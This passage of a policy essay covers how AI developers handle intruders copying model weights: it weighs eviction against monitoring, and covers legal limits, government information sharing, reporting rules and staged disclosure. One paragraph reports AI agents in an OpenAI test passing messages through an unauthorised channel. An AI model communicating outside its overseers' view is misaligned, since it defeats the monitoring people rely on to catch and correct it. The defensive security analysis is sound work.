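The risks can be compared roughly for a developer that has found an intruder partway through copying a model. Suppose that immediate eviction has a 40% chance of missing another way in, and that an intruder who still has one has a 50% chance of getting the rest of the weights. The chance of losing the whole model is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Watching for a week might reduce the chance of missing a way in to 10%, but suppose it also gives the intruder a 20% chance of finishing the copy. The total is

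0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 24%.

If the developer can quietly cut off the weights while it watches the rest of the network, the intruder's chance of finishing the copy might fall from 20% to 2%, which would bring the total to about 7%. To do this, the developer could announce maintenance on the storage system, slow all large transfers or replace the file with a decoy. If it can't do any of these, it should usually evict the intruder at once. Watching is less dangerous when the intruder is tampering with a training run, because the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint as long as the intruder can't alter it.

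Responders who choose to watch a suspected operation need to decide in advance what will make them intervene, such as any contact with the model weights. OpenAI faced a related choice on 27 June 2026, when an alert flagged AI agents that were exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel during a test. The responders let the test continue, and OpenAI later called its response to such signals inadequate, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

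When the developer acts, it should close every known route at the same time by revoking the stolen credentials, rebuilding the affected machines and fixing the original weakness. If the suspect is a person, the developer can first remove their access to the most sensitive material. OpenAI says that, while coordinating with the FBI, it similarly restricted the engineer accused of bugging a conference room.

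### What companies may do and what governments know

A developer can monitor its own systems, preserve evidence, dismiss staff and sue. It generally can't break into a thief's server to delete stolen weights, because American law makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no exception for victims. Deleting one copy would not help much anyway. Rather than break into servers, Microsoft has obtained court orders to take over domain names that state-linked hackers were using.

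The company knows what is normal on its network, but an agency may know that the same server attacked three other companies or that a foreign service has been asking about a particular model. The agency often can't share this, because doing so would reveal a source or because nobody at the company has a security clearance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a dedicated American intelligence programme on threats to AI, faster clearances for key company staff and clear procedures for employees who receive threats.

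An agency's interests can also differ from the developer's. The agency may want the developer to keep watching an intruder so that it can learn about a foreign service, but the developer would bear the loss if the weights were stolen. The agency may also be reluctant to help expose an operation by an ally or its own government. A developer should therefore keep its own evidence and get legal advice before agreeing to leave an intruder in place.

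Reporting duties depend on the company and the harm. A company listed in the United States must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives its signatories five days to report a serious security breach and explicitly includes stolen weights. If a state stole weights and no one was hurt, the developer could therefore have to report the theft under the EU code but not under California law.

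Companies can also share information voluntarily. In January 2025 CISA published a guide to doing so, with one checklist for attacks in progress and another for new vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

### Plans for an AI information-sharing centre

Companies in many industries warn one another about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, to be set up by the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a senior CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government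 does not appear to have opened the centre since. A separate body has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, according to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

Banerjee and Aarne want a centre that passes intelligence in both directions between frontier developers and national security agencies. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. That would be quicker, but a general technology centre may have few members who have investigated a poisoned model or a leak of weights.

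In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle may help fix some of the vulnerabilities that spies exploit, but it is not designed to help a developer that suspects one of its engineers of spying.

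The legal basis for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with one another or the government. It lapsed temporarily in September 2025. Some companies said they would keep sharing, while others would not commit to it, according to FDD (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Industry groups want an extension until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Even if renewed, the law will still require companies to remove personal information that is not directly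 related to the threat, so it is better suited to sharing an attacker's address than a suspicion about a colleague.

On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security information, but adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been absent from public discussion of the group, although it has long been the main contact for companies under attack. For now, a developer needs to arrange a named contact at the FBI or its national equivalent before it has a suspected spy or intruder to report.

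### Disclosure and secrecy

Publishing what happened lets other possible victims search their own systems, as FireEye's warning about the SolarWinds backdoor did. It also lets outsiders challenge a mistaken conclusion, and customers may need to know that a model they use has been altered.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest early on. An announcement prompts the intruder to hide or destroy evidence, and technical details can reveal how the defenders detected the operation. If agencies have supplied information, publishing it could endanger a source. Disclosure could also let colleagues identify a suspected employee who may be innocent. But a developer also has selfish reasons for silence, such as protecting its share price, so the decision should not rest only with the executives responsible for the failure.

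Talos, Cisco's threat research group, warned after the Olympic attack that a false attribution could help the real attacker, who could cite it when denying responsibility. Outsiders also have difficulty assessing accusations made without published evidence, such as those in the American advisory on distillation.

A developer can disclose an operation in stages. It can send addresses and file hashes privately to other developers within hours, tell affected customers once it has cut off the intruder, and publish a technical account when the investigation is over. It can leave the culprit's name out of all three. If it does name a state, it should publish its level of confidence, the explanations it rejected and the state's reply.
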